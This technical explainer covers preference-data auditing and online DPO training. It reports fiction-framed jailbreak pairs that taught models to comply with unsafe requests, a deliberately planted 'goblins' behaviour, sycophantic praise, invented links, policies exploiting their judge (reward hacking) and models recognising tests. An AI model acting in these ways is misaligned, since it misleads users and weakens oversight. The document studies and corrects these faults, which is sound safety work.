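Suppose a refusal concept has ten features. If six of them are present only in a pair's rejected response and one only in its chosen response, the pair scores −0.5. If pairs average −0.30 when the request is framed as fiction and −0.05 otherwise, the difference of −0.25 predicts that DPO will make the model refuse fiction-framed requests less often.

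The subtraction in step 5 removes tendencies found across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. This makes the topics easier to compare, but it also hides any general length bias, so length needs its own check.

The narrower version groups the features that appear in the prompts, then compares the chosen and rejected responses to prompts that strongly express one of these groups. It can find behaviours that involve only about 0.1% of the pairs.

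To test the predictions, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (an $R^2$ of 0.9) for the broad version, and 58% for the narrow one. These figures concern the model's internal features on prompts from the training set, so they don't show how well the method predicts benchmark scores or behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

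The team also planted a behaviour by rewriting about 5% of the SFT responses and replacing about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred text kept mentioning goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated test questions. Reward shaping, among other corrections, greatly reduced this.

### The weakened refusals

The method flagged Dolci pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used fiction as an excuse. In one, the user tells the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer.

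Bhalla and colleagues then measured refusals in four models. Three trained on Dolci, and the 70B model trained on the Tülu 3 pairs. To find the responsible pairs, the team took the average difference between the SFT model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, and used it to score how strongly each response resembled a refusal. They tried two main corrections:

- Filtering dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.
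- Reward shaping kept every pair and used the refusal score as $f$ in the formula above, with a negative $\lambda$. Pairs that reward compliance over refusal then count for less, and pairs that reward refusal count for more.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | DPO, filtered | DPO, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
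| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful responses | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful responses | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

DPO made all four models refuse less often, including on harmless requests that the SFT models had needlessly refused. Filtering brought the rate of harmful responses back to or below the SFT level in every model. On a broader safety score, Llama recovered about 85% of its loss and the others recovered fully. Filtering kept between 60% and 76% of the improvement on harmless requests in three models, but only about 43% in Olmo 3 7B. It changed average accuracy on 17 capability tests by one point or less.

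Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful responses but also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they had before DPO. For a developer who only wants to undo the damage, filtering looks like the better choice. However, the ranking doesn't check whether the request was harmful, so the filter can remove pairs that usefully discourage needless refusals.

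Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product, trained the DPO models and ran the evaluations itself, using Ai2's public test suites. Ai2 (2026) describes its contribution as the open data, intermediate models, training recipes and tests. The table gives the best setting for each correction. This makes the repaired 7B and 8B models look better, since the team tried several settings on them. Outside work gives some support for the regression itself. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* found that Olmo 3 7B became safer during SFT and less safe during DPO, and Geng and colleagues had seen resistance to jailbreaks fall after training on the Tülu 3 pairs.

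### Behaviours nobody had thought to test

The prompt-based version found some stranger patterns in Dolci. When users asked confused questions about physics, the chosen responses praised their deep thinking, while the rejected ones went straight to the answer. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed after DPO, so those tests would have missed this. For another group of prompts, which asked for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, the chosen responses included the scene and the rejected ones were refusals.

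Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each of four such behaviours and tried to remove them from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical features of the fan fiction, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users who ask about physics, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

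The corrections mostly failed, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. That reduction was small, although the team had removed 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response. The team suspects that narrow behaviours are connected to broader ones that the rest of the data still rewards. The SFT data also contained a much larger group of the fan-fiction requests, and changing the preference pairs could not remove them.

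Formatting habits were similarly linked. When the team tried to reduce one, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. A developer who corrects one feature should therefore also measure related ones.

### An audit in five steps

Most of the following checks need no sparse autoencoder.

1. **Read a sample.** Take about 200 random pairs, spread over every source, and guess each label before looking at it. Note any reason for a preference that the instructions to the judge didn't mention. If a fault affects 1% of pairs, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including it. At 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, so reading won't reliably find clusters as rare as the fan fiction. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) provides annotated versions of five public preference sets, including UltraFeedback, for developers who start from one of these. Goodfire has a public viewer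 for Dolci.

2. **Try to predict the label from simple features.** Count tokens, headings, bold phrases, emojis, links, opening compliments and refusal phrases, and record which model wrote each response. Test each feature alone, then fit a logistic regression to the differences between the two responses. Measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends splitting the data by prompt or conversation, so that related pairs don't end up on both sides. If surface features predict the labels about as well as judges agree with one another, the policy can reach a low loss without learning much about quality. Repeat the test for each topic.

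3. **Check safety-related pairs separately.** Sort their prompts into harmful requests, harmless ones, and harmless ones that look harmful. For each group, count how often the chosen response refuses while the rejected one answers, and how often the reverse happens. A total for the whole file hides the problem, because rewarding refusals is right in one group and wrong in another. Have a person read the suspicious pairs before deleting them, since some requests for dark fiction are harmless.

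4. **Look for leaked test questions.** Besides searching prompts for text shared with the tests, search the responses and look for paraphrases. Include descriptions of benchmarks as well as their questions. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during evaluation.

5. **Train a small trial model.** Compare its responses with the SFT model's on a few hundred prompts that aren't in the dataset, using the feature counts from step 2 and the prompt groups from step 3. A random tenth of the data may contain too few examples of a rare fault, so include all the suspicious pairs. Then train again without them, and once more with an equal number of random pairs removed instead. The fault lies in the suspicious pairs if only their removal changes the behaviour.

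When an unwanted behaviour appears only after full training, a developer can trace it back to the preference pairs that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, compare the change in a model's hidden states on test prompts with the corresponding difference for each preference pair. They rank the pairs by similarity and confirm the cause by retraining on modified data. In OLMo 2's DPO stage, this method exposed a harmful form of compliance.

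### Reading the training curves

Trainers usually log the loss, the accuracy (the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly), the average margin between the implicit rewards, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The developer should record all of these for held-out pairs too.

Loss can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the policy ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 1 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −1. The average loss is 0.61. If further training doubles every margin, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss rises to 0.73, which is above the 0.69 at the start of training. The policy has become more confident without ranking more pairs correctly, which is a good reason to stop earlier or look for wrong labels.

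Accuracy is uninformative before the first update because both implicit rewards are zero. After that, rising training accuracy with flat held-out accuracy suggests that the policy is memorising pairs. A very fast rise on both sets may indicate a spurious feature or a formatting fault. The margin scales with beta and depends on whether the loss divides by length, so it has no target value and can't be used to compare runs that differ in these settings.

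The log-probabilities show how the margin grew. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens it more by making rejected responses less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. Raw log-probabilities vary between batches because the text differs. TRL's `rewards/chosen` is easier to read because it compares each chosen response's log-probability with its value under the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, a value of −0.5 means that the log-probability of chosen responses has fallen by 5 on average. A steady fall is called likelihood displacement, which may or may not be harmful.

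All these curves measure the policy on the dataset's responses and labels. If chosen responses comply with harmful requests in both the training and held-out sets, learning to comply raises accuracy on both. Rare faults also barely change the averages, since 260 pairs among 260,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Finding out what the model has learned requires sampling its responses to new prompts.

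### Symptoms and tests

| Symptom | Likely data fault | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Responses become much longer | Chosen responses are usually longer | Retrain on pairs balanced by length |
| Accuracy quickly nears 100%, but the model's responses don't improve | A surface feature or formatting difference gives away the label | Predict held-out labels from simple features, and read decoded records |
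| The model answers more harmful requests | Chosen responses comply where rejected ones refuse | Count these pairs among harmful prompts, then retrain without them |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | Chosen responses refuse where rejected ones answer | Make the same count among harmless prompts |
| Praise or invented links appear in one topic | Chosen responses in that topic contain them more often | Compare their frequency in chosen and rejected responses, topic by topic |
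| Benchmark scores rise, but scores on newly written questions don't | Leaked test questions | Search for paraphrases, then retrain without the matches |
| Held-out accuracy is high, but falls on prompts from a new source | Related prompts on both sides of the split, or a feature specific to one source | Split again by prompt, then hold out a whole source |
| Training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy stays near 50% | Noisy labels or too few distinct prompts | Relabel a few hundred pairs, and count unique prompts |
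| Log-probabilities of chosen responses fall steadily | Responses that are too similar, or unlike the model's own | Compare hidden states within pairs, and check log-probabilities under the starting model |
| Loss stays near 0.693 | Ties stored as identical responses, or truncation that removes the difference | Count pairs that are identical after tokenisation and truncation |

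## Running an online or iterative loop

A developer can audit an offline preference set before training. An online run has no such file, because its pairs appear only as training goes on, so the developer has to check the procedure that produces them:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the prompt-only set.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the judge compare or score the responses.
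4. Form a pair for each prompt, or skip the prompt if the judge finds no clear difference.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Iterative training runs steps 1 to 4 over thousands of prompts, then trains on the whole batch in step 5.

The policy now affects the loss both by generating the responses and by assigning them probabilities. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, calculate the gradient only through the probabilities, treating the sampled text and its labels as constants. If the gradient also accounted for how the policy generates responses, the policy could lower its loss by generating pairs that are easy to rank, such as one good response and one terrible one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* uses a separate symbol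 in the online loss for the copy of the policy that generates the responses.

### Settings for each step

**Number of samples.** Two responses per prompt are enough for a judge that only compares them. A reward model scores each response separately, so eight responses require eight scores, whereas judging every pair requires 28 comparisons. Extra samples help most when good responses are rare. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one solution is 2% with two samples, 3.9% with four and 14.9% with 16.

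**Sampling temperature.** The sampling temperature controls how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible tokens. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and at a temperature of 1 the policy gives three words probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Two samples differ 18% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and the samples differ 47% of the time. In long responses, a temperature that high can cause mistakes the policy wouldn't normally make. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9.

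Sampling from a mixture of models can also give varied pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* introduces IPO-MD, a version of IPO that uses the sampler from Nash-MD. This sampler combines the policy with the reference model by multiplying powers of their probabilities. If the reference model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an equal mixture gives them 0.75, 0.17 and 0.07, and two samples differ about 40% of the time. Such a sampler speeds up learning when it produces good responses that the policy rarely writes, or mistakes that the policy still makes. But the data becomes more off-policy as the sampler moves further from the policy.

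**Pairing and ties.** With more than two samples per prompt, the developer can use the same default as for offline sets, with the best response as chosen and a clearly lower-scoring one as rejected. Discarding near-ties matters more online because one policy's responses are often similar. A pair of similar responses has an unreliable label and can cause likelihood displacement. If a language-model judge changes its choice when the two responses swap places, it has found no reliable difference, and the developer should count the result as a tie. If 15% of a batch of 128 prompts end in ties, about 109 pairs remain, and the developer can draw extra prompts to fill the batch.

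**How often to resample.** Sampling before every update keeps the responses on-policy, but training must wait for generation and judging. With larger rounds, the developer can generate responses on separate hardware and inspect them before training, but the responses become more outdated as the model changes during each round.

**Reference model.** Guo and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference model throughout. *BPO* argues that the policy should instead stay near the model that wrote the current responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, copy the trained policy into the reference model after each round. They say this reduces reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score well without giving better responses.

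The formula for the best policy gives a reason to doubt this. Each completed round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalisation, so after $K$ rounds with the same reward

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original SFT model. Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at a beta of 0.033. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, the better one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other after one round and about 400 times as likely after three. Replacing the reference limits how far the policy moves in each round but removes the pull back towards the SFT model. A developer who does this should also measure the KL divergence from the original SFT model, because the divergence from the latest reference returns to zero at the start of each round.

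### Online AI feedback

In Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback (OAIF), a language model judges two new responses to each prompt, and the policy updates immediately. The team tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They took only the prompts from existing preference datasets.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest of three sizes of a Google model. The judge scored each pair in both orders, and the team averaged the results to reduce position bias. Training used batches of 128 and a beta of 0.1. For automatic evaluation, the team used a different model, Gemini Pro, so that a policy couldn't do well just by fitting the judge used in training. Three human raters also scored responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

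The offline models used the same losses but trained on the human-labelled pairs in the datasets. SLiC, a third loss, stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1.

| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
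| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

In a separate comparison of four methods on summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time. Offline DPO, RLHF, and RLHF with labels from a language model (RLAIF) each won at most 7%.

These results don't isolate the benefit of fresh responses, because the judge changed too. When the team repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges, Gemini Pro measured these win rates for online DPO:

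| Judge during training | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

With a judge the same size as the policy, online DPO still improved on the SFT model but lost most comparisons with offline DPO trained on human labels. Human raters scored the two DPO models almost equally, with averages of 3.41 and 3.46. A strong judge therefore accounts for much of OAIF's advantage on this task.

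A judge weaker than the policy can still improve it, since choosing the better of two responses can be easier than writing either one. On the helpfulness task, PaLM 2-S trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge beat its SFT version 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as judge, these figures rose to 92% and 89%.

The judge's instructions also changed what the policy learned. When the team asked the judge to prefer "helpful and short" responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 90. Asking for "helpful and very short" responses reduced it to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. A conventional RLHF setup would have needed new labels and a new reward model for this. But this flexibility also means that careless wording in the instructions can alter the trained model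 as much as a change to the dataset.

### What current tools do

PaLM 2 is now obsolete, but OAIF's procedure is the basis of Hugging Face's online DPO trainer. The documentation's example trains Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM, a small comparison model, as the judge. Training takes about an hour on eight GPUs. The developers tested the trainer on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models and a reward model. GPT-4o mini rated the 1B model's summaries above the human-written references 62.6% of the time after online DPO, up from 33.0% for the SFT model. For the 6.9B model, the figure rose from 41.5% to 74.2%.

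Responses in that test were limited to 53 tokens, and the trainer subtracted 1 from the reward of any response that reached the limit without ending. This penalty, set with `missing_eos_penalty`, matters because a reward model may give a high score to an unfinished response.

Many newer loops use scores instead of OAIF's choice between two responses. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises OAIF's binary labels as a bottleneck and trains on numerical rewards from a language model. Zhang and colleagues keep the DPO loss but rank the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

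A stronger judge also seems to help models that take images as input. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compared two judges for online DPO, both from the LLaVA 1.6 family, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The smaller judge could improve overall performance, but the larger one gave more consistent gains across benchmarks.

### Iterative training with an outside judge or none

Iterative DPO usually keeps a separate judge, such as a reward model. Guo and colleagues describe a self-rewarding method, published by Yuan and others in 2024, in which the policy also acts as the judge. The developer can prompt the policy to compare two of its responses, as with any other language-model judge. This requires no second model, but it ties the judge's size to the policy's.

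*SAIL* (2026) describes other self-improvement methods that use the DPO model's implicit reward as the judge. This can't work straight after SFT, when every implicit reward is still zero, so the first round needs labels from another source.

An implicit reward also adds no outside information about whether a ranking is right. If the current policy labels a pair by its own implicit reward, the label always matches the order the policy already gives. The measured accuracy is therefore 100% from the start, and training only strengthens existing preferences, including the wrong ones. Repeated rounds don't average out these errors the way votes from independent judges would.

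Afzali and colleagues measured how well small models pick the response that people prefer. Models trained with DPO and judged by their implicit rewards were right 53.8% of the time on average, while the same models trained as reward models reached 64.8%. The models had only 125 million and 500 million parameters, so larger ones may do better, but a separate reward model seems the better choice when labels are available to train one.

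Gains are likely to shrink over successive rounds even with an outside judge, because the worst responses disappear and the remaining ones are harder to rank. If response quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, the judge picks the better of two responses 75% of the time. This falls to 65% when the standard deviation of quality halves, and to 58% when it halves again. More pairs or a more accurate judge can delay the slowdown. A policy that judges itself could in principle become a better judge as it trains, but its own scores can't establish whether it has.

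The number of rounds before progress stops varies by task. In OAIF's summarisation experiment, online DPO's win rate against the SFT model kept rising over about 12,000 updates. A developer should compare every checkpoint with the same fixed opponent, using a judge that isn't used in training, and stop training when the results level off.

### When a useful offline judge fails online

An online judge has to rank whatever the policy writes next, including kinds of response that weren't in the judge's training data, whereas an offline judge ranks only the responses the developer has already collected.

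Afzali and colleagues found that this could reverse the benefit of a weak judge. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter judge on part of an existing preference dataset. The judge's labels had worked well for offline training, so they tried it in an online loop with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy. The table gives the share of responses that a separate reward model scored above the SFT model's.

| Training | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
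|---|---|---|
| Online, dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Online, weak judge | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Online, weak judge with confidence weights | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Offline, weak judge with confidence weights | 61.3% | 56.6% |

For summaries, online training with the weak judge produced a model that scored below its SFT version more often than above it. Confidence weights didn't solve the problem, perhaps because a judge can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. (Elsewhere in the paper, Afzali and colleagues give higher offline results for the same policy, 73.3% and 62.7%, which would make the online loss larger.)

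They attribute the failure to a shift in the policy's responses. When they plotted numerical representations of the texts, these responses occupied a different region from those in the offline dataset. The dedicated reward model also had about 500 million parameters, so size doesn't explain the result. But the reward model may have been the better judge even on the offline responses. Testing both judges on human comparisons of responses from the offline dataset and from the policy would separate the two explanations.

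Guo and colleagues found a similar difference between judges. They ran online DPO with a reward model trained on a fixed dataset, and the resulting model won less than 30% of comparisons against one trained by online DPO with PaLM 2-L as the judge. A large language model may judge new responses better because it was trained on much more varied text.

The judge also needs training on the right mix of tasks. In an offline experiment by Afzali and colleagues, a policy trained with a judge that had learned from 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness comparisons scored about three points lower on helpfulness than one trained with a balanced judge, even with confidence weights. An online loop that adds new types of prompt can create a similar mismatch.

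### How a policy exploits its judge

Online feedback can correct some excesses that offline training misses. After offline DPO, Geng and colleagues' model wrote responses with 81 headings, which an online judge would have seen and could have rejected.

If the judge rewards a flaw, the loop keeps reinforcing it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 to the score for every extra 100 tokens, regardless of quality. In each round the policy writes longer responses, and the reward model favours the longest of them. At a beta of 0.1, each extra 100 tokens multiplies a response's relative probability under the optimal policy by 1.65. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the factor is about 4.5 after three rounds.

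OAIF tended to produce much longer responses than the other methods. Both people and language models often prefer longer text, so some of this growth may have come from exploiting the judge. Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length and found that human raters still scored the online DPO summaries higher within each group, so the method had also improved quality.

The training judge's scores can't reveal this kind of exploitation. Hugging Face's documentation says that rising rewards for both chosen and rejected responses indicate improvement, but those rewards would also rise if the policy were learning to exploit the reward model. In each round, the developer can have a second judge from another model family score a few hundred responses. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's stay flat or fall, people should read the responses before training continues.

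Human comparisons of the latest responses also show whether the judge is still accurate. With 200 comparisons in each round and about 70% agreement between the judge and humans, the developer can detect a fall of roughly nine percentage points or more. If agreement drops, the developer needs either new labels on recent responses for the judge or a different judge. The developer can retrain a reward model during the run, but this makes the process more complicated and expensive.

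### Prompts that stop being useful

With online training, the developer doesn't have to collect responses in advance but still needs suitable prompts. Guo and colleagues took training and test prompts from the same kind of data, so their results don't show how well OAIF handles new kinds of request.

A prompt can also become less useful as the policy improves. Suppose a checker labels solutions to a mathematics problem as right or wrong, and a preference pair needs one of each. If the policy solves the problem half the time, two samples form a pair 50% of the time. This falls to 18% when the policy solves the problem 90% of the time, and to about 2% at 99%. Problems that the policy never solves produce no pairs.

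For open-ended requests, the judge's scores serve the same purpose. A developer can record how often each group of prompts produces a clear winner, then replace the groups that no longer do. Some easy prompts should remain, or training may damage abilities the model already has.

### What sampling costs

Sampling four 500-token responses for each of 10,000 prompts generates 20 million tokens. An offline run can reuse these responses for three epochs, but a fully online run samples new ones each epoch and generates 60 million tokens in total.

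The judge may have to read far more text than the policy writes. The estimates below use the earlier budget's figures for prompt length, the length of the judge's instructions and output, and token prices.

| Judging method for one pass | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores four responses | 27 million | None | Own hardware |
| Language model scores four responses separately | 47 million | 4 million | $159 |
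| Language model compares all six pairs in both orders | 202 million | 12 million | $626 |

A rough calculation for an 8-billion-parameter policy uses two arithmetic operations per parameter for each generated token and six for each training token. Generating the 20 million tokens takes about 0.3 EFLOPs, where one EFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations, and training on one pair per prompt takes about 0.7. Generation often takes longer than one would expect from these figures, because the model must write tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished response at once.

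### Selecting prompts before sampling

The usual way to select pairs saves training time but not sampling time, because the developer has to generate and score every response before choosing. Zhang and colleagues designed DOTA to choose the prompts first.

DOTA looks for prompts on which the policy favours the wrong response. Its measure, preference perplexity, is

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

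A high value means that the policy gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. The policy calculates both log-probabilities while writing the responses, so the measure costs almost nothing extra. DOTA estimates it for unused prompts in four steps:

1. Sample responses to a random 3% of the prompts and have the reward model label them. Use these pairs to train an embedding model, which turns text into numbers, to place each prompt near its finished pair.
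2. Group all the prompts by their embeddings. Prompts in one group should now lead to similar pairs.
3. Choose a group, generate pairs for some of its prompts, and update the group's average PFP. Repeat until the new pairs cover 30% of the prompt pool.
4. Train on these pairs, replace the reference model, and start the next round. The experiments used three rounds.

In step 3, DOTA chooses the group $j$ with the highest value of

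$$\overline{\text{PFP}}_j + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{T_j + 1}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{C}{1+T}$$

where $T_j$ is the number of times it has chosen the group, $T$ is the total number of choices and $C$ is the number of groups. The second term favours groups that it has rarely tried. Suppose there are ten groups and DOTA has made 20 choices. A group with an average PFP of 5.0 and eight previous choices scores 5.39. Another with an average of 4.8 and only one previous choice scores 5.62, so DOTA picks it next.

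The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. Every method except full sampling used 30% of the prompts or pairs for training.

| Method | Compute (EFLOPs) | Average, nine objective tests | Average, four open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None | 36.7 | Not given |
| Random prompts | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| SeRA, selecting pairs by implicit reward | 10.9 | 39.6 | 58.3 |
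| Less-is-More, using implicit and external rewards | 11.3 | 41.6 | 60.0 |
| Every prompt | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| DOTA, generating all pairs before selection | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| DOTA, selecting prompts first | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

DOTA matched full sampling with about 30% of the compute. Choosing prompts at random saved just as much compute, so the benefit of DOTA's selection is that it scored 3.5 points higher than random prompts on the objective tests and 4.7 points higher on the open-ended ones.

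The theory behind PFP is less convincing than these results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a higher PFP guarantees a larger gradient. They replace the reference model often enough to keep every pair's gradient weight near 0.5, so the gradient of the log-probability difference determines the size of the update. But a large log-probability difference can have a small gradient. PFP may work because improbable tokens often, but not always, produce larger updates.

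Like the reference margin, PFP uses total log-probabilities, so response length distorts it. Selecting high PFP values therefore favours pairs with longer chosen responses, and probably selects some mislabelled pairs too. A developer who adopts DOTA should compare the selected pairs with a random selection, checking response lengths and a sample of the labels in each.

### What to log

Without a saved record, nobody can later find out which pairs taught an online model an unwanted behaviour. Each comparison should leave a record with these fields:

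| Field | What to store | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text, source, and a permanent identifier | Finds overused prompts and sources that no longer give clear winners |
| Responses | Every sample, including unused ones, and whether each ended or reached the limit | Allows relabelling and reveals truncation |
| Policy | Checkpoint, update number, temperature and other sampling settings | Dates a behaviour and shows how old the responses were |
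| Reference model | Checkpoint | Allows the developer to recalculate the loss |
| Judge | Exact version, full instructions and settings | Detects changes in a judge whose provider updates it under the same name |
| Judgment | Scores in both orders, written reasons and final label | Reveals position bias and weak preferences |
| Selection | Which responses formed the pair, or why the prompt was skipped | Shows how the rules for pairs and ties changed the prompt mix |

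Saving log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model also helps to detect displacement. Hugging Face's trainer logs their averages for chosen and rejected responses. It also logs the judge's scores, the KL divergence, the variety of the policy's output and the share of responses that end properly. It can show sample responses during training, but a few samples don't replace a complete record.

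Storage is rarely a reason to save less data, because 20 million tokens of text take up 80 megabytes at about four bytes per token. Once the run ends, the saved comparisons form an ordinary offline preference set, which the developer can audit, relabel with a better judge or use to train another model.

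## What offline and online comparisons show

An online loop costs more than a single offline run, and most experiments suggest it produces a better model. But switching to online training usually changes several things at once: the responses are fresher, the judge may be better, the judge labels more pairs, and the run uses more compute. When online AI feedback beat offline DPO on summaries, for example, a stronger judge accounted for much of the advantage.

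### One loss and one set of labels

An early attempt to separate these causes came from Google DeepMind. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models online and offline with the same IPO loss. They used four public preference sets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots side by side. For each set, they took the following steps:

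1. Train a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels. This "golden" model stands in for human raters.
2. Relabel every pair with the golden model.
3. For the offline runs, train the policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online runs, train a smaller preference model on the same relabelled pairs, then have it judge the policy's new responses.

The policy and the smaller preference model both had 770 million parameters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online learner has an obvious advantage because it observes the true reward for each new attempt. Here the online policy received only the smaller preference model's predictions, and that model had learned from the same labels that the offline policy used directly.

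Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. They then used the golden model to compare each policy's responses with a fixed opponent's on 2,048 prompts.

In both kinds of training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same distance, online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline but only one configuration online.

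(The main text of the paper prints the IPO target as $\beta/2$, which would make a larger beta weaken the regularisation. The loss in the appendix agrees with the original IPO paper.)

### Five possible explanations

The team tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more kinds of response | Save the online run's pairs, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
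| The offline responses are too poor | Have the final online policy write both responses | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| The offline policy ranks pairs too inaccurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Almost no relationship |
| The pairwise loss causes the problem | Train only on the winning response | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

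The shuffling test is the strongest evidence that fresh responses matter in themselves. An online run of 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each produces 128,000 labelled pairs. Training offline on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy trains on the same batch at every step. Shuffling the pairs removed most of the online advantage, even though the responses and labels stayed the same.

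Shuffling may move a pair that the policy generated near the end of the online run to the tenth update, when the policy would hardly ever generate either response. It may also move poor responses from the first updates to near the end, when the policy no longer makes those mistakes. Small amounts of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date.

Offline training barely improved the SFT model even when the pairs contained good responses, generated by the final online policy and labelled by the golden model. IPO's theory predicts a much better result, but it assumes that every possible response has some probability of appearing in the data. A well-trained policy generates only a narrow range of responses, so its pairs contain few examples of what the SFT model would write.

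Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the preference dataset correctly by implicit reward, while online policies ranked 50% or slightly fewer correctly, even though they wrote better responses. The probability of the winning responses fell in every run, most sharply in the offline runs. None of the policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance, which is another reason not to use the implicit reward as a judge.

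When the team replaced IPO with SFT on the winner of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter more for losses that also lower the probability of a response. Larger policies also benefited more from the shuffled data in two of the three tasks that the team tested at several sizes. As the policy grew, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank considerably, but the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank much less.

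### Offline data close to the starting model

In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues varied which models generated the two responses in each pair, and the golden model labelled all the pairs. They compared the original pairs with three new sets. The first paired responses from the SFT model and the online policy after 800 updates, the second paired responses from the policy at 800 and 4,000 updates, and the third took both responses from the policy at 4,000 updates.

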